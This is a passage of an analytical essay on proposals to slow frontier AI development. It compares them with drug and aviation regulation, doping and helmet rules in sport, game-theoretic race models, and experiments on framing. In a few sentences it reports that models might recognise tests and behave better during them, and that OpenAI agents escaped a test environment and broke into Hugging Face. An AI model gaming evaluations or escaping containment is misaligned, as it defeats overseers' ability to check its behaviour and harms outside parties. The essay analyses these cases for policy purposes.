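After the MAX, the most pressing question is who chooses the evaluators. The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving* raises it, as do experts whom Reuters consulted. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to be independent and rules out those who own shares in the company. But an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism, even if it owns no shares. The simplest remedy would be for a government to appoint or at least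 approve the evaluators, as Amodei's June proposal allows.

### Medicines and the missing endpoint

Drug regulators demand more evidence before a sale than aviation regulators do. After laboratory and animal tests, a drug company gives a new medicine to a few dozen people, usually healthy volunteers, to find a safe dose. It then tries the drug on perhaps a few hundred patients to see whether it seems to work. Finally, it compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. Fewer than one in ten drugs that enter human trials are approved. Amodei puts the typical time at seven to eight years in both the United States and Europe.

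The argument for a similar licence for AI is that it would put the burden of proof on the company. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), refused to approve the sedative thalidomide because she found the safety data inadequate. She did not have to prove that the drug was dangerous. In countries that had allowed it, more than 10,000 children were born with severe malformations. A regulator with Kelsey's powers could refuse to approve an AI model simply because its developer had no good answer to a reasonable question.

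The FDA, however, approves a drug for a particular use. The trial has an endpoint, an outcome chosen in advance, such as blood pressure after 12 weeks or survival after five years. A general-purpose model has no single use. The same system can correct a student's essay and search a company's network for security holes, and no endpoint covers both. Goodman, a legal scholar who has examined proposals to regulate AI like medicines, consumer products, nuclear weapons or pollution, concludes that the law will have to borrow from many precedents rather than follow any one of them.

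Amodei's proposal avoids part of this difficulty by testing for dangers instead of uses. A regulator can test whether a model could help an amateur make a pathogen without knowing what customers want from the model. Drug approval doesn't cover every use either, since doctors may prescribe an approved drug for conditions that nobody tested it on. But the FDA can weigh a drug's side effects against its benefit for a specific illness. A regulator that looks only at four dangers has no benefit to weigh them against, so it would have to set fixed limits. It is also much harder to define a measurable endpoint for loss of control, one of the four, than for knowledge of pathogens.

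AI models also differ from medicines in that they might recognise a test and behave better during it. Volkswagen's diesel cars are a closer precedent, because the company programmed them to detect official emissions tests and to limit their pollution properly only during those tests. Researchers in West Virginia exposed the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road. The equivalent for AI is to study what models do in everyday work, and Apollo plans to check whether OpenAI's models have attempted subversion when used inside the company.

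Critics of drug regulation argue that slow approvals kill people. Victims of a harmful drug can publicly blame the regulator who approved it, while patients who die waiting for a good drug rarely know that it existed, so officials have reason to be too cautious. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat tried to calculate how strict the standard for approval should be. By convention, a trial may have at most a 2.5% chance of passing a drug that doesn't work. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, they found that a chance of 24% to 28% would minimise the total harm. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, the best figure was 1.2% to 1.5%, so the usual standard was too lax.

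How strict approval should be depends on who bears the risk. A patient with pancreatic cancer has little to lose from a new drug and might gain years of life. If an AI model helped somebody start an epidemic, most of the victims would have gained little or nothing from the model, so the standard should be stricter. The objection to slow approval is stronger for the products that AI helps to invent. Amodei himself wants the FDA to approve new drugs faster, and worries that AI will produce more of them than the agency can handle. He also notes that in four years AI went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. At that pace, a model would be obsolete before it got through a seven-year approval process.

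### What aviation had that AI lacks

Certification worked in aviation partly because the same laws of aerodynamics apply to every wing. Engineers who have tested one wing know a good deal about its copies and about next year's design. AI developers have no comparable theory of what a model will do. Customers also connect a released model to new tools and give it instructions that no tester thought of, and some deliberately try to make it misbehave.

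Aviation also had a large number of flights to learn from. As a rule of thumb, if something happens n times without an accident, one can be 95% confident that the accident rate is below 3/n. A year of 40 million flights without a fatal crash would show that the risk was below about one in 13 million. People use chatbots far more often than they fly, so regulators could measure common failures, such as bad medical advice, very precisely. This method doesn't work for a catastrophe that must not happen even once.

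No one keeps a good enough count of AI failures either. Wray (2026), in *AI companies shouldn’t wait for failure to build safeguards*, reports that Stanford University's AI Index recorded 233 AI incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. This is a 55% increase, but people also used AI more, and the Index's count doesn't show whether each use became riskier. Aviation statistics also measure use, in flight hours. Daleo, in *NTSB Slams NYT Magazine Article On Aviation Safety*, reports that between 2010 and 2024 the number of accidents in American civil aviation, including private planes, fell by 20%, from 1,507 to 1,201, while the rate per 100,000 flight hours fell by about 32%, from 6.6 to 4.5.

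An AI failure can be much harder to notice than a plane crash. For example, a model might write software with a weakness that an attacker finds two years later. But AI investigators can run a stored copy of a model a thousand times in the same situation to see how often it does the same thing, whereas the NTSB can't fly a wrecked aircraft again.

Failures can also happen before a product is ready to be certified. A prototype aircraft endangers few people besides its test crew, but in July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An inspection at release would have come too late. Amodei's November proposals therefore include a risk assessment before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and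 Lawmakers Warn*.

The biggest gap legislators could close is in sharing information about what goes wrong. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots about their own mistakes and near misses, and the FAA usually doesn't punish an unintentional error that a pilot reports promptly. AI companies have had no such national system. METR published an investigation of the Hugging Face attack, but it has no power to demand documents. Senator Edward Markey has proposed a five-member board that would have that power, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*. Like the NTSB, it would publish its findings but make no rules. It would also collect anonymised reports of near misses. The bill deals with cybersecurity, so it would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face but probably not a chatbot that encourages a suicide.

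Companies could also share more information without waiting for a law. After the accident at Three Mile Island, nuclear operators realised that one bad company could ruin public confidence in all of them, so they set up an institute through which their experts inspect one another's plants. The Los Angeles Times article *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026), whose author sits on the institute's advisory board, recommends the same for AI. He distinguishes learning about risks, which the institute does, from imposing rules and penalties, which it leaves to others. Aviation similarly divides the work between the NTSB and the FAA. But he concedes that industries police themselves partly for fear of government intervention, and he doubts that AI companies have much reason to fear it. AI companies also guard their methods closely, and Reuters reported in October that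 both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

### Why airlines stopped advertising safety

Airlines have one of the best safety records of any industry but hardly mention it in their advertisements. Gioino (2026) explains why in the Fortune article *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*. The historian Richard Popp says that by the 1930s airlines avoided showing mountains, night flights, large bodies of water or maintenance work in advertisements, because these might make customers think of a crash. In the 1980s, during a wave of hijackings and bomb threats, Pan Am did advertise its security. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. The aviation security expert Glen Winn says the bombing finally persuaded the whole industry to drop the word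 "safe".

Gioino thinks Amodei is making Pan Am's mistake, because presenting Anthropic as the careful company leads the public to conclude that AI is dangerous. One of Anthropic's television advertisements showed a burning house and rows of tombstones while a voice asked whether AI can be trusted, and Altman at first took it for a parody.

This may well be right as marketing advice, although the evidence is thin. Gioino cites polls in which Americans distrust AI, but the polls don't show that Amodei's warnings caused the distrust. Amodei blames the industry for not yet delivering its promised benefits, and in his June essay he rejected the idea that AI needs "better marketing", because people are worried about real risks. Gioino also grants that talk of safety reassures business customers, who provide most of Anthropic's revenue.

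Pan Am is a doubtful example because the trouble with its campaign was at least partly that its security was bad. In 1992 a jury found the airline guilty of wilful misconduct over its baggage security on Flight 103, and a more tactful advertisement would not have improved that security. Modern airlines can keep quiet about danger because the FAA certifies their aircraft and the NTSB publishes what went wrong after a crash, so passengers don't have to rely on the airline's word. The airlines of the 1930s also kept quiet, when flying was far more dangerous than it is now, but leaving mountains out of their advertisements did not make passengers any safer.

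## Sport: helmets, doping and rules that bind every competitor

In 1969 an opponent's stick fractured the skull of Teddy Green, an ice hockey player for the Boston Bruins. His teammate Don Awrey announced that he would wear a helmet, whatever anybody said. Schelling (1973) begins *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* with this story and adds that anyone who watched the Bruins on television knew Awrey still played without one. The heads of several AI companies now talk about slowing down much as those players talked about helmets, as something they think would be wise but don't want to be the only ones doing.

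### Why players voted for helmets they would not wear

Thomas Schelling, an economist who later won the Nobel Prize, took hockey players' reasons for not wearing helmets from an article in *Newsweek*. Some were vain, some feared ridicule, and many believed that a helmet would make them play worse. One player admitted it was foolish and said he went without only "because the other guys don't". He thought nobody would mind if the league made everyone wear one. According to the Taipei Times (2005), players who chose to skate without helmets almost always favoured a compulsory rule when they voted in secret.

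The players' choices were consistent, because a player getting dressed decides only what he will wear, but his vote helps decide what everyone will wear. If a helmet narrows his view a little, the rule narrows his opponents' view by the same amount, so he gets the protection without being at a disadvantage.

A rule can also change what a choice means to other people. Schelling points out that a helmet worn voluntarily may look cowardly, but nobody thinks a baseball player is timid for wearing the batting helmet his league requires. Similarly, investors might punish an AI company for slowing down alone, but not if the law required the delay.

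The National Hockey League made helmets compulsory for new players in 1979, when most players already wore them. Players had different reasons for going bareheaded, which helps explain how helmets could spread without a rule. A player who feared ridicule would put on a helmet once enough others had, but one who wanted a slight advantage would still be tempted to go without even when everyone else wore one. Schelling therefore distinguishes problems in which the better outcome sustains itself once people expect it from those in which somebody has to enforce it. Much of the argument about slowing AI is about which kind of problem the companies face.

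### The doping game

Doping is a clearer case of a problem that needs enforcement. Suppose two equally good athletes each decide whether to take a banned drug. The drug improves performance but damages health. In the table, the first number is what the outcome is worth to athlete A, the second what it is worth to athlete B:

| | B stays clean | B dopes |
|---|---|---|
| A stays clean | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
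| A dopes | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B stays clean, A gets 3 points by staying clean and 4 by doping. If B dopes, A gets 1 point by staying clean and 2 by doping. Doping therefore gains A one point whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both dope and get 2 points each, although they would have had 3 each if neither had doped. They are as evenly matched as before, but both have damaged their health.

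A promise to stay clean doesn't help, because each athlete gains a point by breaking it. A ban helps if it takes more than one point from a doper. With certain detection and a penalty of 2, doping against a clean rival is worth 4 − 2 = 2, less than the 3 for staying clean, and doping against a doper is worth 2 − 2 = 0. Both athletes would vote for this ban even though it removes the option each would otherwise have chosen.

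Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Schelling extends it to many people and asks how many must cooperate before the cooperators are better off than if nobody had cooperated. He calls this number k. If k is six in a field of ten, six clean athletes can gain from an agreement among themselves, though they will resent the other four, who gain even more. If k is ten, the agreement fails if even one athlete refuses.

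### What the developers say they would do

Arguments about AI often use the prisoner's dilemma without mentioning athletes. In July 2026, Axios applied the term to the employees' petition for an international slowdown, whose signatories stated that no single company could ease off because of "intense competitive pressure". Rodriguez (2026), in a podcast episode for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, makes the same argument using an analogy with brakes and speed limits. She notes that in 2025 OpenAI added to its own rules that it might relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that Anthropic narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a dangerous model in early 2026.

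By September the companies' leaders were more outspoken. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called racing ahead at all costs "absurd" and wrote that no company had solved enough of the safety problem to keep growing at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Altman wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", and that he would need the government's help for international coordination, as quoted in ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). Musk, by contrast, expects research to continue at the same speed and suggests that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities from the public would not have prevented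 the attack on Hugging Face, which began in a test.

In the doping game, an athlete dopes even when certain that the rival is clean. If AI companies mean it when they say "We would slow down if our rivals did", racing alone cannot be worth the 4 in the table to them. Suppose it is worth only 2, because a company that races alone can still lose control of its model. Each company then prefers to slow down if the other does, and to race if the other races. An agreement between them would hold without penalties if each thought the other more likely than not to slow down, because slowing down would then be worth more on average than the 2 it gets by racing.

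These situations have names in the race model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. Aditya Sinha explains in The New Indian Express that both players race in "Preemption", while in "Trust" both would prefer to pause but fear that the other will cheat. In "Subversion", the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. Sinha thinks Amodei assumes Subversion in his September essay, because he calls for chip controls to hold China back. In the model, though, the laggard stops sprinting if it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, and having fewer chips does not make it stop.

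It isn't clear from the companies' conduct which game they are playing. OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks in the summer of 2026, a move that no player in the doping game should make alone. But it had just suffered an embarrassing security failure, and a short pause did it less harm than another failure would have. Rodriguez expects pauses to set companies back further in the future. Today a company that pauses for a month loses about a month of its lead, but if a rival's AI could do all the work of AI research, the rival might gain several months in that time.

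### When racing is a losing bet that everyone takes

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models each company as dividing its resources between speed and safety, rather than simply choosing whether to race or slow down. Speed improves a company's chance of being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), while safety lowers the chance of what the paper calls doom. In the model, as the number of companies grows, each devotes a larger share of its resources to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

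Their most striking result is that above a certain number of companies, all of them race even though each expects to lose by it. An example with invented numbers shows how. Say the winner gains 100, a catastrophe costs every company 100, and its probability is 20%. With N equally good companies, each expects

0.8 × 100/N − 0.2 × 100.

This is 20 with two companies, zero with four and −10 with eight. But if one of the eight dropped out, it would give up its chance of the prize and still suffer any catastrophe. It would expect −20, unless its departure made the race much safer, so it stays in. Executives can therefore believe that the race is bad for their own company and still join it, without being dishonest or irrational.

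The model is more hopeful than the doping game, in which athletes have the same reason to dope even if a rival stays clean. If one company can convincingly commit to a slower and safer course, the others should slow down too. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, concludes that companies may ask for common rules because these relieve the pressure on them to neglect safety.

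This is a theoretical result, and nobody has shown that real AI companies respond to one another in this way. Amodei believes they do, and calls Anthropic's strategy a "race to the top". In an example of his that Mowshowitz quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, new recruits who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice tell this to the companies they turned down, which then take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz likes this but replies that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which gives its rivals a reason to race too. Both effects may be real, and the model doesn't establish which is larger.

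### What a league can do

The hockey league could order an unhelmeted player off the ice, but no organisation has similar power over AI developers. Attempts to create one have gone badly. According to The New Indian Express, a proposal for a self-regulating body collapsed in August 2026 after the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI called Trump and argued that it would entrench the three leading companies.

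Sport also starts again every season, so an athlete who stays clean and loses one year begins the next with the same number of points as everyone else. An AI company that falls a year behind may lose customers, investors and researchers, and under Rodriguez's assumptions its rivals' lead keeps growing.

Competitors outside the rules are a larger problem. In 2025 the Enhanced Games, a company that lets athletes dope openly, paid the swimmer Kristian Gkolomeev a million dollars for swimming 50 metres freestyle slightly faster than the world record after taking banned drugs. Swimming's governing body did not recognise the time, and no clean swimmer lost a medal. But a company outside an AI agreement could sell its model to the same customers as the companies inside it, and could cause the disaster that the agreement was meant to prevent.

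Schelling uses whaling to show how outsiders can undermine an agreement. If enough ships outside it hunt without limit, the whales disappear however carefully the other ships behave, so the restrained whalers gain nothing. Each ship that joins also leaves more whales for those that don't. The American government makes essentially this argument against an AI slowdown. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause", the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September. He may be right that an agreement among American companies isn't enough. But the whaling example supports a wider agreement as much as it supports hunting without limit.

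### How weak tests undermine a rule

Suppose doping still brings one extra point, but a test catches a doper with probability q. A penalty of F points deters doping if q × F is greater than 1. If the test catches half of all dopers, a penalty of just over 2 is enough. If it catches one in a hundred, the penalty must exceed 100. There may be no penalty that large, since the standard punishment for deliberate doping is a four-year ban.

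Real tests seem to be closer to the bad case. In 2011 the psychologist Rolf Ulrich and colleagues surveyed athletes at the world athletics championships in Daegu, South Korea. A date known only to the athlete determined whether he or she answered a question about doping or a harmless one about a birthday. Nobody could tell what a particular "yes" meant, but the researchers could estimate from the total that about 44% had doped in the past year. Official tests at the championships were positive for 0.5% of the athletes tested. If those athletes were typical, the tests caught about one doper in 87.

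That comparison is somewhat unfair to the testers, because the survey covered a whole year and many drugs leave the body long before a competition. Athletes who misread the instructions may also have distorted the estimate. But even if only a tenth of the athletes had doped, the tests at Daegu would have missed 19 out of 20 of them.

The largest doping cases came to light mainly because insiders talked. Lance Armstrong won the Tour de France seven times and boasted of passing hundreds of tests, until American investigators built a case against him from his teammates' testimony in 2012. At the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, Russian officials passed athletes' urine through a hole in the laboratory wall at night and replaced it with clean samples. The laboratory's director revealed the details after fleeing to the United States. Testers have also had some success with stored samples. The International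 Olympic Committee caught more than 100 further athletes when it retested samples from the 2008 and 2012 Games with newer methods.

These cases are a reason for an agreement between AI companies to protect employees who speak out and to keep training records for later inspection, as well as to improve the tests. Verification between governments has the added difficulties of any arms treaty. Weak tests do harm even when nobody wants to cheat. If companies would slow down as long as they trusted one another, but an inspector can't tell who is complying, each company has to guess whether the others are, and one that assumes they aren't will race.

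### When the league disputes the harm

The National Football League (NFL) behaved differently from the league in the helmet story, which will enforce whatever protects the players. In 1994 the NFL set up a committee on brain injuries and chose a rheumatologist to lead it. Committee members published a series of papers that played down the danger. In one, from 2005, they claimed that professional players "do not sustain frequent repetitive blows to the brain on a regular basis". That year the pathologist Bennet Omalu described a degenerative brain disease in Mike Webster, a retired player who had died at 50. Committee members asked the journal to retract Omalu's article.

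At a hearing in October 2009, Representative Linda Sánchez compared the NFL's position on concussions to the tobacco companies' denials. Two months later a league spokesman conceded that concussions can cause lasting problems. Thousands of retired players sued, accusing the league of hiding what it knew, and it has since paid them more than $1 billion in a settlement, without admitting wrongdoing. It is still uncertain how common the brain disease chronic traumatic encephalopathy is among players. A 2017 study found it in 110 of 111 brains of former NFL players, but families had mostly donated the brains because they suspected something was wrong.

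Unlike the AI industry, the NFL could change the rules for all its teams at once, had a fixed season, and faced no threat from another league. Competition between teams therefore can't explain why it took so long to act on injuries. The league sold the game that was injuring the players and ran the research into those injuries. A body set up by AI companies to control their pace of development would have much the same conflict of interest when deciding whether a member's model was too dangerous to release. The companies' openness about danger in general would not remove that conflict, since the NFL never denied that football was rough.

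NFL players had at least agreed to play. Their consent was defective if the league misled them about brain damage, but they knew they might be hurt and they were paid for it. Spectators faced none of that risk. Most of the people at risk from AI are like the spectators in that they never agreed to play. As The New Indian Express points out, OpenAI's agents attacked companies that were not its customers, so no customer's choice could have put a price on the damage. A secret ballot of players was a good way to decide on hockey helmets, but a secret ballot of AI executives would leave out nearly everyone the result affects.

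### Is AI a race at all?

Politicians who oppose AI regulation often say that America is in a race with China. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) collects examples. The Trump administration called its AI plan "Winning the Race" and proposed to cut red tape. Senator Ted Cruz wanted to beat China by innovating faster instead of adopting "European style regulations". Lobbyists used the race to argue for a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Vice President JD Vance warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI.

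Law professors Arbel and Tokson object that AI development, unlike a race, has no finish line. The space race had one, which was landing on the Moon. They argue that a lead in AI is temporary because knowledge spreads. Google published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it kept the methods secret, but the model's success showed competitors that the approach worked. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Going faster may therefore speed up a rival too. Arbel and Tokson also fear that talk of a race creates one, because each country sees the other's investment as a threat.

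Arbel and Tokson admit that some leads last for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and the machines that make advanced chips, but those depend on factories and practical skill that are harder to copy than an algorithm. The more serious exception is an AI that improves itself, since a small lead might then grow very quickly. They expect diminishing returns and electricity shortages to slow that self-improvement. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, published on the blog Astral Codex Ten in 2023, Scott Alexander named rapid self-improvement as one of two assumptions that would make AI a race. The other is that somebody careful knows how to make AI safe and must get there before somebody careless. He doubted the first assumption and objected to the second because nobody yet knew how to make AI safe.

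Arbel and Tokson published their article in May 2026, before the summer when, according to Amodei, AI drastically sped up its own development. If he is right, leads are less likely to stay temporary. But the speedup would also make racing more dangerous, so his account isn't only an argument for going faster.

Katja Grace, who runs the AI Impacts surveys, has a different objection. In a 2023 article for Time, she compared AI developers to a crowd on thin ice who could all reach riches on the far shore by stepping carefully. One person thinks the ice may break if he sprints, but he reasons that Bob might sprint anyway and would be less careful. Sprinting can drown the sprinter, so this differs from an ordinary arms race, which the side that builds more weapons can win.

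Whether to sprint depends partly on how bad it is to come second. Suppose the first to arrive gets 100, the second gets w, and both get nothing if the ice breaks. Bob is sprinting, which gives the ice a 20% chance of breaking. If the other person sprints too, the chance rises to 40%, and each is equally likely to be first. Walking is worth 0.8 × w, and sprinting is worth 0.6 × (100 + w)/2. The two are equal when w is 60, so someone who values second place more than that should walk even though Bob is sprinting. Bessent's remark that "nothing else matters" if China pulls ahead amounts to setting w at zero, which would justify sprinting, but he has not shown that second place is worthless.

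*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, has sliders that let readers enter their own estimates of the probability of doom and other quantities. This is sensible because people who disagree about slowing AI may agree about the logic and differ only in their estimates.

The usual reply to Grace is that the companies are obviously racing. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) answers that what people are doing is a separate question from what would benefit them. A room full of people playing chess isn't a chess tournament if all the prizes are for draughts. She now compares the situation to cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies can, although nobody has checked whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. A reader objects in a comment that whoever first builds a superintelligence that obeys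 them gets nearly everything and has the losers at their mercy. Some developers do hope for and fear this outcome, but it depends on how likely the first superintelligence is to obey anybody, and that uncertainty is why Grace chose a horse with unknown contents.

### Do companies want rules in order to hurt rivals?

If common rules would help every competitor, it is no surprise that some competitors ask for them. Trump finds it very surprising. In September 2026 he asked when in the history of business an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". Vance said that AI companies begging for regulation felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026). (His horse contains lobbyists.)

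The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit, for example to keep out new firms. The gains go to a few companies, which have every reason to lobby, while the costs fall on millions of customers who barely notice them. Schelling also warned, in a footnote, that when people in a prisoner's dilemma look for a way to cooperate, that is their problem, "not necessarily ours", because they may be "conspirators organizing a monopoly".

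Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) uses one of Stigler's own examples, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which in 40 years never let a new airline onto the main American routes. It warns that the same could happen in AI, because a large company can pay for audits that a start-up can't afford. But the board controlled routes and fares, while other officials certified aircraft. Congress ended the controls on routes and fares after 1978 but kept the safety rules, and flying continued to get safer. The example is therefore good evidence against letting a regulator decide how many AI companies there should be, but much weaker evidence against safety tests. The Chicago economists' model is more awkward for supporters of regulation on this point, since one of the policies it favours is limiting the number of competitors.

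Philip Morris is a better test of the suspicion. In 2009 the company, which sold about half the cigarettes in the United States, supported the law that gave the FDA power over cigarettes. Its main rivals opposed the law. It restricted advertising, which smaller brands needed more than Marlboro did, and required new products to get permission that most existing ones did not need. Critics called it the Marlboro Monopoly Act, but Philip Morris's share of the market did not grow. Leading health campaigners had wanted such a law for years. The share of American adults who smoke fell from 20.6% in 2009 to 11.6% in 2022, though higher taxes and electronic cigarettes probably explain much of that fall. Philip Morris was very likely acting in its own interest, which justified reading the clause on new products closely but did not justify rejecting the law.

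David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, makes the most detailed charge of this kind against Anthropic. In a 13 September post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down. He wrote that their two companies were the frontier and that, by their own account, their lead was growing, so they needed no permission or antitrust exemption. If they insisted on their preferred rules first, he wrote, people would know it was "just another bid for regulatory capture".

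In Schelling's terms, Sacks is saying that k is two. If OpenAI and Anthropic are so far ahead, they can slow down together and still lead. This is a strong argument against waiting for a treaty. But he also says they should simply agree not to build superintelligence, and antitrust law exists to stop competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. His estimate of k has also become more doubtful. By December, according to the South Korean news site OhmyNews, Google's Gemini 4 scored higher than both companies' models in several areas on some evaluations. The OhmyNews article treats Google's success as the real motive for Amodei's second essay.

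The suspicion that a leading company wants a slowdown to protect its lead is reasonable. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. Motor racing has two ways of slowing everyone after an accident. Behind a safety car, the field bunches up and the leader loses most of the lead. Under a "virtual" safety car, every driver must slow down and the gaps stay roughly the same. A waiting period of equal length for every company resembles the virtual kind, which favors the leader. That is an argument about how to design the rule, however, and race officials still slow the cars to clear wreckage when doing so helps the leader.

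Sacks's criticism became more specific in October, when he wrote that some ideas in a bill drafted by Anthropic "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). The bill would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Sacks objected that leading models use about 100 times as many (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). He added that a start-up that merely adapted a freely available model above the threshold would presumably face all the same duties.

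Amodei had answered an earlier version of the charge in October 2025. According to MEXC's *CEO Anthropic membantah 'klaim tidak akurat' dari czar AI Trump David Sacks*, he said that tens of thousands of start-ups were Anthropic's customers, so harming them would make no sense for the company. This is a good reply for most start-ups, but it doesn't cover the few that train their own models and are rivals as well as customers. Sinha points to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon and adds that companies don't usually capture a regulator that is punishing them. But the Pentagon would not necessarily run the new system, and a company can be in dispute with one part of a government while seeking the support of another.

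The New York legislator Alex Bores makes the opposite accusation, that technology companies praise regulation in public while paying lobbyists to fight it. He points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat compulsory outside audits in several states. If audits were a cheap way to crush start-ups, OpenAI should have welcomed them. Critics can't consistently accuse the same company of wanting a rule because it hurts smaller rivals and of lobbying against that rule.

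The dispute over the threshold, at least, can be judged without knowing Amodei's motives. The European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵ operations for its strictest duties on general-purpose models, so Anthropic did not invent the number. California's 2025 law uses 10²⁶ and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Congress could raise the threshold or copy the revenue condition, and either change would exempt most start-ups but not Anthropic. If Anthropic lobbied against such a change without a good safety reason, Sacks's accusation would be much more believable.

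## Experiments on how comparisons change judgement

People who compare AI companies to cigarette makers or hockey players usually hope to change what their listeners want done about AI. Psychologists have tested whether comparisons can do this, though mostly using made-up scenarios about wars and cities.

In *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), the psychologist Thomas Gilovich gave 42 political science students an imaginary crisis, in which a dictatorship threatened a small democratic neighbour, and asked what the United States should do. Some students read a version with reminders of the Second World War, in which refugees fled in railway boxcars and officials met in Winston Churchill Hall. Others read a version in which the refugees fled in small boats and the hall was named after Dean Rusk, Secretary of State during most of the Vietnam War. The paper also describes two experiments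 on American football.

Students given reminders of the Second World War, which many people blame on the appeasement of Hitler at Munich in 1938, favoured intervention more than students given reminders of Vietnam. The reminders, such as the name of a hall, had no bearing on whether an intervention would succeed. In the football experiments, the 14 sportswriters and 18 college coaches made the same mistake despite their experience. They rated invented players higher if the descriptions included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional.

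The samples are very small. With 42 people split into two equal groups, the margin of error on the difference between their averages is about 0.6 standard deviations either way, which is larger than many of the effects psychologists study. The experiments are good evidence that a surface similarity can influence advice, but they are poor evidence of how large that influence is.

### Crime as a beast or a virus

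The best-known experiments on metaphor and policy are about crime. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave people a short report on rising crime in a fictional city called Addison and asked what the city should do. The report described crime as a beast in one version and as a virus in the other. Beforehand, 28 other people had said how they would deal with a real beast or a real virus. They wanted to hunt the beast and cage or kill it, and to find the source of the virus and stop it from spreading.

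Among the 485 students in the main experiment, those who had read about crime as a beast were more likely to propose catching and jailing criminals, while those who had read about it as a virus were more likely to propose reducing poverty and improving schools. In the next experiment, with 347 people recruited online, the two versions differed by a single word. About 71% of the "beast" readers proposed tougher enforcement, compared with 54% of the "virus" readers. That 17-point gap was larger than the gap of about ten points between Republicans and other participants. When asked what had influenced them, participants usually pointed to the crime statistics, which were identical in both versions.

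Three more experiments explored how the metaphor works:

- Participants thought of a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a report without either word. Their proposals did not differ, so the word alone was not enough.
- Participants chose which of four subjects to investigate, such as the schools or the police. They tended to choose one that fitted the metaphor they had read.
- When the metaphor came at the end of the report instead of the beginning, it had no effect on that choice.

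Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that a metaphor influences people by shaping how they interpret what they read afterwards. This is plausible, and it would give the first comparison in a debate an advantage. But the experiment that presented the metaphor late had only 190 participants, and a study of that size can easily miss a difference of ten points.

Later papers have overstated these results. *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) says that the virus metaphor led people to endorse rehabilitation over punishment, although a majority of those who read it still proposed enforcement. *Narrative Frames* (Stone, 2026) cites a follow-up as evidence that advocates can use metaphors to overcome fixed biases in politically divided communities, but the participants in that follow-up were individuals who read a paragraph on a screen.

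Gerard Steen and colleagues could not reproduce the effect in four experiments, published in 2014 as *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* They added a version of the report with no metaphor for crime, and removed wording that might have reinforced one of the metaphors, such as the city's "defense systems have weakened", which suits a virus. In two of the experiments, they asked for people's opinions both before and after they read the report. People favoured enforcement more after reading it, but it made no difference whether the report called crime a beast, a virus or neither.

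Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 with *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*. New surveys showed that American opinion on crime had shifted since their first studies, which began in 2008, so they argued that researchers need up-to-date information on how people see the policy options. They found the effect again in two new experiments with revised materials. They had reported in 2013, in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, that the metaphor influenced even people who could not remember it.

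The reply may be right, but if a metaphor's influence depends on the exact policy options and the state of opinion that year, campaigners can't count on it to persuade the public. Sample size may also explain part of the disagreement. With about 170 people in each group, an experiment will reliably detect only a difference of about 15 percentage points or more. If the true difference is smaller, some experiments of that size will find it, others won't, and those that do will tend to exaggerate it.

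### The average effect

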